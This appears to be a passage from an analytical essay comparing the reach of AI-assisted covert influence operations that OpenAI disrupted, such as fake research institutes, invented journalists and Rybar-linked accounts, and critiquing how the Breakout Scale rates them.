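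The Burke Institute most resembles Dark Clark in method because both operations ran a fake research organization. The institute's main product was a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia over Western countries. Its website listed famous scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky as experts. Brandt, who works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, writes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the site also listed at least three current or former council experts who had never heard of the institute. Brandt adds that the operators tried to put fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting sites. The institute has disputed press reporting on OpenAI's findings.

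Few people saw most of the institute's posts, but some Telegram channels connected to the operation had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category 3 on a scale that measures past spread. Brandt and OpenAI both considered the institute itself more significant than its audience because the operators could have expanded it later, which the scale doesn't take into account.

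The two operations that ran false research bodies are two categories apart. The gap comes from the emails to schools, which the operators could have sent without running a research center. Nothing public suggests that the Social Research Center's better staff and original research account for it.

Fish Food, OpenAI's name for a group of accounts linked to Rybar, had by far the largest known following. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One of Rybar's two founders is a former press officer of Russia's defense ministry, according to The Record's *Russian propaganda network uses ChatGPT to plan influence operations in Africa*.

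OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives view counts for the six tweets generated from a single prompt in this case. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and was posted by an account with over 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Because the same model had written both in one batch, OpenAI concluded that the difference in followers was the more likely explanation for the gap in views.

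Fish Food's users also edited proposals for interference in Africa. The most ambitious would have cost up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no real-world activity that matched these plans and no mainstream outlet amplifying the posts, so Fish Food stayed at the top of Category 3.

Stop News got an even lower rating, although its YouTube channel with an AI-generated newsreader had about 255,000 views across 50 videos. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had shared the videos elsewhere or that the media had cited them. The main X account of Stop News's Africa-focused brand had 172 followers.

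More people may well have watched a Stop News video than read about the school in Lima. The ratings would still be correct under the scale's rules, because the school story spread from schools to newspapers and then to a politician, while the videos stayed where the operators had put them.

Bogus Bylines ran for longer than the single Peruvian episode. OpenAI found articles from July 2025 to October 2026, according to Antoniuk, and one of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers. The Middle East Monitor, based in Britain, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists, according to an NBC News count cited by NPR. It has since taken down their author pages.

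Not all of the placements required an editor's approval. One persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts before publication, so an article there is closer to a social media post than to a newspaper story. The Category 4 rating also stretches the original definition a little. Nimmo described traditional media as outlets that do not mainly publish online, such as newspapers and television stations, whereas Bot Mutiny describes the Iranians' targets as small and medium online outlets. Updating the definition makes sense because many serious outlets now exist only online, but it makes Category 4 easier to reach than it was in 2020.

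### Real outlets and fake accounts

Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI exposed 30 covert influence operations and found that the ones that got content into real media outlets tended to reach further than the ones that relied on fake social media accounts.

There is good reason to expect this, because a newspaper already has readers, some of whom trust it, while a new fake account has no readers and no trust. This also fits Nimmo's remark in a Michigan Public story (2024) that distribution is the main challenge. Articles may also stay online longer. Platforms look for fake accounts and delete them, but an editor who doesn't know that a story came from a foreign operation has no reason to take it down.

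The pattern is partly true by definition, though, if OpenAI measured reach with the Breakout Scale. Mainstream media coverage puts an operation in Category 4. An operation that stays on social media can't get past Category 3 unless a celebrity or politician repeats its message, it leads to concrete action, or it calls for violence. A comparison of 30 operations will therefore show higher scores for those with media coverage, even if hardly anyone read the articles.

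The comparison may also make placing content in real outlets look more effective than it is, because it counts only operations that persuaded at least one editor, while the operations that relied on fake accounts include many that nobody noticed. A fairer comparison would include everyone who tried to get into the press, including those whose pitches every editor ignored. OpenAI might be able to make that comparison, because it can see when users ask for help with a pitch. The coverage does not include the number of emails the Iranians sent to get almost 100 articles published.

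The best evidence for the pattern comes from operations that tried both methods, because the operators and their resources were the same for each. The Iranians' comments drew few likes, views or replies, while their articles appeared in outlets with substantial audiences. The results were similar for an operation OpenAI called No Bell, which wrote about African politics and generally praised Russia. One of its Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers, and three newer ones had almost none. But OpenAI found 53 articles, published on African news sites, under the byline "Dr Manuel Godsin," an apparently invented scholar with a supposed doctorate from Norway. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category 4.

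Even these cases do not show how many people read the articles. An outlet's two million Facebook followers might have seen a particular piece, like the 126 million Facebook users in Nimmo's example. If reach means the number of people who saw something, Fish Food is a counterexample, because its operators had access to accounts with large followings and apparently did not need a newspaper.

It is also unclear how well the 30 operations represent the rest. All of them used OpenAI's products and were caught by OpenAI, so groups that relied on other models might never appear in the sample. In February 2026, OpenAI described a ChatGPT user connected to Chinese law enforcement whose status reports mentioned thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models that the operation ran locally. When ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, the operation apparently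 went ahead without it.

In that case the missing evidence would probably not have changed the pattern much. The posts OpenAI found had almost no engagement, but OpenAI had not seen everything, since the user reported that platforms had removed nearly 200 of the accounts within days. Other Chinese campaigns have also done poorly on social media. In June 2026, OpenAI found no meaningful breakout from one that tried to turn Americans against new data centers. But successful fake accounts may be harder to catch than unsuccessful ones, because responses from real people make them look less fake. If so, OpenAI's sample understates how well the method works.

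Operations that avoid publicity are harder still to compare. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale is better suited to operations that need to go viral than to others. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI put the public part of an operation it called Vague Focus at the low end of Category 2, but did not rate the attempts to manipulate people privately because it had too little evidence. Dark Clark's research center could pose the same difficulty. If the operators wanted contacts among Latin American experts more than they wanted readers, the center could have served them well even if no newspaper mentioned it.
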